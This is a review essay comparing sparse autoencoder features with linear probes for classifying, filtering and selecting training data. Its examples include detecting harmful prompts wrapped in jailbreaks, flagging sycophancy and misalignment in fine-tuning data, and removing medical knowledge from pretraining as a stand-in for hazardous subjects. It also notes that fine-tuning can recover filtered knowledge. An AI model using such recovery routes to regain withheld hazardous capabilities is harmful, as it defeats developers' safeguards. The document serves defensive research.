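- unequal groups, with positives making up between 5% and 95% of the data
- wrong labels, for up to half of the examples
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example in language

Features gave no average improvement under any of these conditions. They can fail when texts are changed. For example, a feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 at finding English sentences with that phrase, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French words at all.

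Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had seen an advantage for features. On 60 of the datasets, they took each feature's maximum across all tokens but gave the baseline only the last token, and the features' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Anthropic had pooled its baseline too, by taking the maximum of each number in the activation, but those numbers have no individual meaning, and pooling them this way works poorly. When the team added a probe that learns which tokens to weight, the features' share fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline, though the features still won on a few datasets.

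### Choosing a feature by its label or by example

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured how much detection performance is lost by relying on a feature's label. They took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. The 144 training examples for each concept combined texts containing it, written by a language model, with negatives taken from the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The test set also had hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The table shows the mean AUC over two layers in each model.

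| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Best single feature on the training examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 |

In the bottom row, each concept was the feature's own label, so these features should have done well if the labels were accurate. Using the examples to choose the feature recovered most of the loss, so the main problem was probably that the labels matched the features poorly, rather than a lack of suitable features. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the automatic labels. In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, the best feature for telling whether a place is in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers, so nobody searching by label would have picked it.

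There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. Counting words did almost as well as the best single feature, which suggests that many of the concepts, or the generated texts, have telltale words. Hedging or flattery would be harder to detect by counting words. The paper also describes its pooling as the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another. Taking the mean would put features at a disadvantage, since they tend to be active on only a few tokens.

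When *AxBench* added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, the methods' ranking barely changed. *AxBench* also ranks methods for steering a model. *Steering LLMs?* disputes its conclusion about SAEs in that ranking, but searching data doesn't involve steering.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using features to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. They had expected features to do well at this. A probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts it is trained on. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

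The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests were inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. Some of the harmless prompts were tasks such as counting the words in a quoted harmful request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used other jailbreaks and disguises.

The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single feature couldn't separate the two groups in the training data. A classifier on about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe.

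This is partly because the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues trained one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them, and the second scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. They also doubt whether "harmful intent" is a simple combination of a few features, since it depends on what the people who label the data consider harmful.

The comparison was slightly unfair to features, because inspecting them helped the team clean the probe's training data. A feature for question marks separated the groups well, since only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences from the data before training. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on the test.

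### Results since then

Work from 2026 mostly agrees. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers trained on SAE features and on raw activations both averaged 92.21 across eight text datasets. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best features of each text raised the average to 92.38, which is hardly worth the extra computation. The paper has a corrigendum, so the decimals deserve little weight.

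Artificial data allows a stricter test because researchers know every true concept in it. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), probes reached an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their artificial data. The gap also appears outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the paper's tests for that task.

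Gallifant and colleagues (2025), however, found that features beat probes on safety-related datasets when they pooled over all tokens and used every feature. Their probes used only the last token, a weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues had shown to matter. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also differ in how they choose features and which classifiers they train. That seems right, so a feature classifier may still beat a probe on a particular task. Training a good probe alongside it would show whether it does.

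### Flagging training data with a trait direction

Difference in means did best in *AxBench*, and it can work without labelled data if a model can produce the examples. Chen and colleagues (2025) used it this way to build persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. It collects activations from examples with and without the trait and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

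*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar recipe and gives the details. For each trait, five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) call for the trait and five call for its opposite. Each goes with 30 user questions, which gives 150 activations per side. With h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ as the two averages, the direction is

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

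To score a training sample, one runs it through the model, averages the activations over the answer's tokens and takes the dot product of that average with d. The result is the sample's projection. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) with the trait and (1, −3) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). A sample whose average is (2, 5) has a projection of 5.2 and one whose average is (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2, so the first would be flagged sooner.

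Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between these projections and how a model's character changes after training on the data. The correlations don't establish that removing the flagged samples would prevent the change. Xiao and Aranguri tested whether it would, using a related method on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data.

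OLMo 2's developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Afterwards, it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri computed a direction for this behaviour by averaging, over 150 prompts that triggered it, the difference in activation between the compliant answer and the answer the model gave before this training. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the preferred one's. They then ranked all the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour's direction, changed 30,000 of them and retrained the model.

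Removing the pairs cut harmful answers by about 62%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut them by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking the pairs with an LLM judge or a method based on training gradients left more harmful answers, so the direction probably found pairs that contributed to the behaviour but that the judge had ranked too low. Using the direction on the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. These results cover only one behaviour in one model, because every test required a full retraining.

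Some traits are hard to remove by filtering. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 5% of a model's training answers to show traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, then tried to stop the model from learning them. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits than adjusting the reward or steering the model during training. This is unsurprising, because an answer's overconfident tone doesn't come from just a few words. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) summarises a whole dataset as one activation pattern instead of scoring individual samples, then adds the pattern to the model's activations on test prompts and checks for unwanted behaviour. A developer can use this to anticipate problems before training, but not to identify the samples responsible.

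Trait directions may also help with the main weakness of probes, which is that a probe trained on one dataset can fail on another. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model answer questions as various deceptive and honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower. They found the three directions along which the characters' activations varied most and trained probes only on the activations' coordinates along those directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activation, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. DeepMind's team had hoped SAE features would provide this kind of benefit. The evidence so far covers two small models and two traits, deception and sycophancy.

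### When features still have a case

Features need no examples, so they are the quickest option for someone who has none and finds a promising label. *AxBench* suggests reading some of the returned texts before trusting that label. This advantage mostly disappears once the searcher has even a handful of examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including some on features, with only 1 to 10 spam emails. Training with 1,750 normal emails, rather than as few as the spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. People searching for rare content usually have plenty of normal text, so most could do the same.

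A language model can write more positive examples for training probes. In the spam test, doubling the number of examples this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Using ten or twenty times as many examples made the average probe worse, probably because it began to fit the language model's style. Probes on features kept improving, which is a small point in their favour. But spam is an easy concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim don't claim that the results carry over to subtle misbehaviour.

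A better reason to use features is to see why a classifier flagged an item. Anthropic and DeepMind both found flaws in their own data by reading the features. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large general corpus and reading the highest-scoring texts. But a probe has only one direction, which may mix several reasons for a flag, while a feature classifier lists those reasons separately.

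Features can also expose wrong labels, because an SAE is trained without labels and can't learn the errors in them. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for bad grammar didn't match many of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe trained on the dataset. An ordinary probe had also flagged many of these sentences as suspicious, so the problem could have been discovered without the feature.

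The remaining case is a search for many concepts at once. One pass through the reader model gives the strength of every feature, while each probe needs its own examples. But Wu and colleagues put the cost of an example at under $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. They released training data for about that many concepts. Probes can also share one pass through the model, since each needs only a dot product with the stored activations. This doesn't affect the argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Features can also supply the labels for training a classifier that needs less compute.

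## Removing medical text from a pretraining corpus

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used features to label the training data for a classifier. They wanted to stop a language model from learning medicine by filtering its pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which it first learns to predict the next token. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills. The filter also had to leave neighbouring subjects intact, especially biology.

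The usual alternative to filtering is to train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people can get at it with jailbreaks or further training. Some developers therefore already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2, a biological model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants). Researchers can filter genomes by organism, but web text isn't catalogued by subject, so filtering it requires a classifier.

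### Why every token needs a label

Earlier filters removed whole documents, but medical content is spread thinly across many documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the flagged documents would discard a lot of non-medical text and leave medical sentences in the others.

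Language models can learn from short passages, as when GPT-2, an early model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal uses the same masking and also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

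Both methods need every token labeled "medical" or "not medical". A language model can easily label documents, but it was less obvious how to label millions of single tokens. An SAE already gives every token a set of feature strengths, and the features have descriptions.

### From features to token labels

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Take a published SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Rathi and Radford found that later layers tended to have better features for this task.
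2. Have one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe each feature, and another, Claude Sonnet 4, sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical.
3. Score how well each description fits its feature, using a test from EleutherAI's labelling tools, and drop features that score below 0.9. This leaves 600 medical features.
4. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their mean strength.
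5. Extend the label to any adjacent token on which at least one medical feature has a positive strength, and repeat until no more tokens qualify.

Rathi and Radford based their definition of "medical" mostly on the subjects of three medical tests they later gave to the trained models. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and the pharmaceutical industry, but excludes epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

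In an invented example, the text is "then insert the catheter slowly", each word is one token, and three medical features are relevant. If the health feature has a mean strength of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, its cut-off is 0.2 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.0. The other two cut-offs are calculated the same way.

| Token | Health information (cut-off 3.0) | Medical devices (cut-off 1.65) | Surgical procedures (cut-off 2.1) | Labelled medical |
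|---|---|---|---|---|
| then | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| insert | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Second round of spreading |
| the | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | First round of spreading |
| catheter | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.4 | Before spreading |
| slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Only "catheter" exceeds two cut-offs. The label then spreads to the adjacent "the", which has a small positive strength on the device feature, and from there to "insert". It stops at "then" and "slowly", which have no positive strength on any medical feature. If "the" had also been at zero, the label would not have reached "insert". The label spreads because the filter has to remove whole phrases, and "insert" is part of the medical instruction even though the word is common elsewhere.

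A rule that required only one feature would label too much text as medical. The 600 features range from broad ones, such as "references to health and medical information", to narrow ones, such as research data on a single drug, Galafold. Biochemistry tokens often activate the broad ones. With the cut-offs above, "enzyme" in a text about photosynthesis might have a strength of 3.4 on the health feature and zero on the others, so a one-feature rule would label it as medical but a two-feature rule would not.

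Requiring a second feature also reduces errors from features wrongly described as medical. Suppose 30 of the 600 features aren't really medical, and each exceeds its cut-off on one in 1,000 non-medical tokens. If they do this independently, about 3% of those tokens exceed at least one cut-off, but only about 0.04% exceed two. The real benefit is probably smaller, because several wrongly described features may respond to the same thing. The rule can miss medical tokens, such as the name of a rare drug that activates only its own narrow feature.

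### A classifier trained on the token labels

Rathi and Radford used SAE features to label a sample of the corpus, then trained a probe on those labels to filter the whole corpus. The probe needs much less compute than the SAE, which would have required running a model with 9 billion parameters over all the text. They also cite the evidence that linear probes do better than features once the concept is known.

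The sample came from 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. Rathi and Radford trained the probe on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The models they would later train split text into tokens differently from Gemma, so they had to transfer the labels from Gemma's tokens to the new ones. If a medical Gemma token covered only part of a new token, they labelled the whole new token as medical.

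The classifier needs context from both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which is meant may come later. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear probe to their combined activations.

They compared classifiers by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. ModernBERT-large, a general 395-million-parameter model, scored 0.794 on validation data and 0.812 on test data. A pair of custom models, each with only 61 million parameters, scored 0.830 on validation data and 0.880 on test data. Adding medical papers to the custom models' training text made little difference, but larger models scored higher. The final classifier used the 224-million-parameter size and scored 0.856 on validation data and 0.894 on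 test data.

These F1 scores measure agreement with the SAE's token labels. Rathi and Radford call those labels the "ground truth", but they don't report having people check them. They chose the rule's cut-offs and other settings "mostly by inspection", so they evidently looked at some of the output, and they describe the labels as mostly good but noisy. An F1 of 0.894 therefore shows that the classifier learned to reproduce the pipeline's labels, but not how often a doctor would agree with the classifier or the pipeline.

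Rathi and Radford accept part of this point. They say a good classifier should not match the labels perfectly, because it should learn the general pattern and ignore errors in the labels. But when the classifier disagrees with a label, either one may be wrong, and the score always counts the disagreement as the classifier's mistake.

Precision on the real corpus could also be lower than the F1 suggests. The classifier's reported error rate is 11%. If that is for the test data, an F1 of 0.894 implies that about half the test tokens were medical. If only 20% of tokens in the corpus were medical, and the classifier got 11% of each kind wrong, its precision would be 0.178/(0.178 + 0.088) ≈ 0.67. About a third of the tokens it removed would then be non-medical, even by the SAE's labels.

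*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies features to a related task, stopping a chatbot's answer as soon as it becomes unsafe. It uses labels for whole texts to select the features (typically 32) that best separate safe from unsafe texts, then scores each token with a weighted sum of those features. For comparison, people marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. The points where the system stopped, as a share of the response's length, had a similar distribution to the positions of the first tokens people marked.

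This check is limited because Fang and colleagues selected responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, and because the two distributions could match even if the system stopped in the wrong place in many responses. Precision and recall on the marked tokens would have been more informative, and Rathi and Radford could measure both on a few hundred medical and biological passages.

### How much medicine the models lost

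Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They first compared the models' loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. To turn a difference in loss into a more meaningful number, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. If the filtered model used compute C and the unfiltered one would need only C₀, then

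slowdown = C / C₀

After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the large difference between the methods. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and the smallest model would have used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating the trend to models smaller than any in the comparison.

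The test text also favours token filtering. Rathi and Radford took medical papers, removed the non-medical documents, and used the SAE pipeline to remove unrelated tokens. The test loss therefore mainly covers the kind of token the classifier had learned to filter. If the SAE has no features for some branch of medicine, the filter will tend to leave text about it in the corpus, and the test will tend to exclude that text.

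Exam questions don't have this problem, because people wrote them without reference to features. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. This is the best evidence that the token labels captured medicine well enough for filtering. However, the definition of "medical" was fitted to these exams, so the result is little evidence about subjects the definition excluded, such as psychiatry.

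The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Rathi and Radford say that token filtering made the answers about ten times less likely to be correct, though a figure caption in their paper gives a reduction of up to 20 times. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

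### The cost to biology

Rathi and Radford compared the side effects of the two kinds of filtering by varying the classifiers' cut-offs to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, training a model with 521 million parameters each time. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did. One would expect this if document filtering discards the biology that surrounds a few medical sentences.

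On multiple-choice questions, the largest models with token filtering still did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered model, but no worse in other sciences or in non-science subjects. Some loss in biology is probably unavoidable, because human physiology is part of biology but also counts as medicine here.

### Relearning and refusing

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they also applied RMU to unfiltered models. RMU is an unlearning method, which means it changes a trained model so that it loses some knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the one with RMU. Loss masking needed three times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times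 as many.

Filtering also has to start early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Token removal helped a model learn to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising them. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford suggest that after token removal the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is fairly easy.

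Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for keeping the hazardous text. They put a special token before hazardous sentences in further pretraining, then train the model to give hazardous answers after that token and to refuse without it. They identify those sentences with dense embeddings rather than features. On one model, the method cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while general accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. In a separate experiment, they varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless virology questions.

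The two results are compatible because Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse a whole subject, while Lee and colleagues' models had to separate hazardous from harmless questions within one subject. Filtered models seem poorly suited to the second task. In another of Rathi and Radford's tests, small models with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. But the marked model still contains the hazardous knowledge, so the method works only if the developer keeps the weights private and controls who can use the token.

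### Noisy labels and coarser labels

Since the token labels are imperfect, it matters how much errors reduce the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly switching some of the final classifier's decisions. If the classifier has accuracy a and they switch a share r of its decisions, the error rate becomes

1 − a(1 − r) − (1 − a)r

With a = 0.89, switching 10% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were many.

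Random errors are a poor approximation of the errors made by a feature-based filter. Random errors might leave one mention of insulin in ten in the corpus, while a filter using an SAE without a suitable feature could leave nearly all of them. A model trained on the filtered corpus could then learn that part of medicine almost normally, even if the filter's overall error rate were low. The experiment doesn't show how often such gaps occur or how much they matter.

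Lowering a weak classifier's cut-off makes it catch more medical tokens and also remove more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that this remedy works if the model being trained is large enough to learn other subjects from the remaining data. But it makes every model somewhat worse at those subjects, and they tested it only on models with up to 521 million parameters.

They also trained classifiers on labels made without features. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or whole sentences, and each token took the label of the document or sentence that contained it. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels scored only slightly lower than one trained on the SAE's labels, although the scoring favoured the SAE because it treated the SAE's labels as correct. Filtering with the coarser classifiers also did slightly less harm to models' medical ability for the same damage to other subjects,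 and the gap grew with model size.

The features helped, but the project could have largely succeeded without them. Their advantage over sentence labels may be smaller than it looks, because the medical test text had been cleaned with the SAE pipeline. The reported comparisons also omit an obvious alternative, which is to have a language model mark the medical phrases in each text directly.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a classifier can learn from the labels of a less accurate one. They trained a probe on a model with only 13 million parameters, then trained the larger classifier on the probe's labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than its training labels for tokens, but less accurate for documents. The token result supports their hope that a token classifier can smooth out some of the errors in feature labels, though they again measured accuracy against the SAE's labels.

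### Text about medicine and text that teaches it

The filter is supposed to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine, but the classifier finds tokens about medicine. A report on a drug company's quarterly sales is about medicine under Rathi and Radford's definition, but it would do little to help a model diagnose patients. A biochemistry passage on how a molecule blocks an enzyme falls outside the definition but could help a model understand how drugs work.

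The first kind of relevance is a matter of topic, and a person can judge it by reading the text. The second is a matter of influence, and depends on what happens in training. For a set of tokens S, one can define the influence on medical ability as

influence(S) = (medical loss after training without S) − (medical loss after training with S)

A positive value means that the model learned some medicine from S. Measuring this value for every token would require retraining the model billions of times, so researchers estimate it, usually from gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model.

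Rathi and Radford measured the combined influence of the removed tokens by training models without them. The poor exam results show that models learn a lot of medicine from those tokens, but not which tokens mattered, and a large share of the removed text may have had no effect. The classifier may also have missed some influential tokens.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compares the two kinds of relevance using an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of over 160 billion tokens. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, while a gradient method was better at finding passages that influence the model's prediction of it. The two sets of passages overlapped more with larger models and more training text. If the same is true of medicine, labelling by topic should be a better guide to what to remove for large models than for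 the small ones Rathi and Radford trained.

Filtering by topic may work less well for removing behaviour than for removing knowledge. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies training examples that make models misbehave more generally. It used a rubric to score the examples on properties such as how wrong and how assertive they were. The scores correlated somewhat with the examples' estimated influence, but filtering by score worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so influence may have to be re-estimated for each new model, whereas topic labels can be reused.

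The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Medicine is a broad area with a distinctive vocabulary, so it is well suited to labels based on features. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model can acquire unsafe abilities from harmless text that has passed a filter. Better topic labels couldn't prevent that, because they would correctly mark the text as harmless.

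Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by estimated influence as a next step, but they haven't tested it. So far, filtering has had a stronger effect on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

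## Choosing training examples by their features

Rathi and Radford used features to identify text a model should not learn from. Features can also help select training examples. Developers often have more training data than they need, and a well-chosen part of it can work as well as the whole, with less compute. Researchers usually judge a selection by how well the model trained on it performs, so nobody has to decide whether each example is relevant.

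### Matching a target distribution

Many filters score each training example separately and keep those above a cut-off. This can fill the training set with near-copies, because if one picture of a dog scores high, so do a thousand similar ones. Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Matched Data, Better Models*, score the selected examples as a set instead. Their method, Submodular Distribution Matching (SDM), chooses pairs of images and captions for training vision-language models, which learn to connect the two. It has three steps:

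1. Train an SAE whose features are "monotone".
2. Use a target dataset to estimate how the features should be distributed.
3. Select a subset of the training data whose features have a similar distribution.

Monotone presumably means that a higher strength always stands for more of the concept, so it makes sense to add up a feature's strengths across images. The numbers in a dense embedding can be negative, so one image could cancel out another when their embeddings are added.

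"Submodular" refers to diminishing returns. If a set S is contained in a larger set T, adding a new example x raises the score of S by at least as much as it raises the score of T:

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

A simple function with this property is

f(S) = Σ_j p_j ln(1 + m_j(S))

where p_j is feature j's share in the target and m_j(S) is its total strength in the selected set. The logarithm makes each further unit of the same feature worth less. If the strengths of n features must add up to a fixed total M, f is highest when 1 + m_j = p_j(M + n). For a large M, the features then occur in almost exactly the target's proportions.

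In an invented example that uses this function, the target is 50% dogs, 30% streets and 20% food, and only three of four images can be selected. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the image that raises f the most.

| Image | Dogs | Streets | Food | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | **1.10** | | |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
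| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.33** |
| D | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.69 | **0.69** | |

The algorithm picks A, then D, then C. Image B had the second-highest gain at the start but adds little once A is in the set. C also loses value after the algorithm picks D, because D already shows a street. The final set is 38% dogs, 38% streets and 24% food. Scoring each image separately would have selected A, B and D, which together are 68% dogs and 9% streets.

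Checking every subset of a large dataset is impossible, but the greedy choice has a guaranteed minimum value if f is submodular and never falls when examples are added. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a subset of that size. *Revisiting Matching Pursuit* (2023) uses this guarantee for a different selection problem. The guarantee covers the value of f, not the accuracy of a model trained on the subset.

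Das and colleagues tested SDM on DataComp-medium, a benchmark in which researchers choose the training data but not the training procedure. They report that, among methods that use only the benchmark's own data and no external models, SDM had the best accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) and the best average over 38 tasks. On the full benchmark, which allows external models, SDM came within 1% of the best results and used less than a fifth of the leading method's GPU hours.

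Like the feature indexes for document search, SDM doesn't need feature labels, because its target is just a set of numbers.

### Ranking features without a target

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, select data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. They find the most prominent features in the full training set, without using a separate target dataset, and keep the examples that express those features most strongly. They read the data with Google's Gemma 3 12B and an SAE of about 65,000 features, then use the selected examples to train other models.

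Each feature j gets an importance score:

importance_j = μ_j ‖w_j‖ / H_j

Here μ_j is the feature's mean strength over the dataset, ‖w_j‖ is the length of its decoder column, and H_j is the entropy of its non-zero strengths, which is larger when they vary more. The formula favours features that are common or strong and whose strength is similar whenever they are active. Swift and Psounis reason that a model learns more easily from steady signals. But this kind of entropy depends on the units, so dividing all the strengths by ten could change the ranking.

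The method keeps the four highest-ranked features and adds a fifth at random for diversity. An example's score is the average strength of these five features on its last token, the only token at which the reader model has processed the whole text. The 100 highest-scoring examples become the training set. All training sequences are 256 tokens long, so that no method can do well merely by picking long examples.

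Swift and Psounis compared the method with GRAPE, which chooses examples that fit what the model being trained already tends to write, and S2L, which chooses examples by how a smaller model's errors on them change during training. The table gives two scores, each averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference model's. The benchmark score combines six standard tests.

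| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks | Qwen 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 3 8B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random examples | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 chosen by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

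Swift and Psounis's claim that their method is competitive with GRAPE and S2L is fair, but the table doesn't show that any of the three reliably beats random selection. AlpacaEval used only 300 prompts, so Llama's score of 0.95% means about three wins per run, compared with about one for GRAPE. For Qwen, a single run with a win rate near 14% has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the 1.66-point lead over random examples. On the benchmarks, training on the full dataset was clearly best for both models, and random examples beat the feature-selected ones for Llama.

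The paper's main measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower one. It was 20.51 for feature selection on Qwen and 18.92 for the full dataset. In preliminary tests on a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, feature selection scored higher than random selection with 100 examples (4.18 to 2.77), barely higher with 1,000 (2.87 to 2.82), and lower with 10,000 (3.82 to 4.42). Swift and Psounis suspect that their method adds too many random features at that size.

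### The four features

The same four features came top in both datasets. Swift and Psounis looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

| Rank | Label | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | possessive 's | None |
| 2 | numbers after quotes | Spaces before numbers, and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's" |
| 3 | No label | None |
| 4 | quotation marks followed by numbers | None |

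Only the second feature has both a label and examples to check it against, and the label doesn't clearly match the examples. Swift and Psounis acknowledge that the features' meanings are largely unverified.

The first feature may account for nearly all of the effect. In a preliminary run with 100 examples, selecting with it alone gave the same scores on every test as selecting with five features. Its label refers to possessives, but it is hard to believe that possessives make a training example valuable. The feature might respond to something else, or the examples it selects might share another useful trait. For example, spaces before numbers and "Let's" would both be common in friendly answers with numbered steps, and an LLM judge might rate that style highly. This is a guess, but reading the 100 selected examples would be a quick way to check it.

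The top ten features were also identical in the two datasets. Swift and Psounis think this suggests that some features are generally associated with following instructions. But a formula that gives high scores to common, steady features might well pick the same ones in any English text. Ranking the features on news articles would help distinguish these explanations.

### Covering as many features as possible

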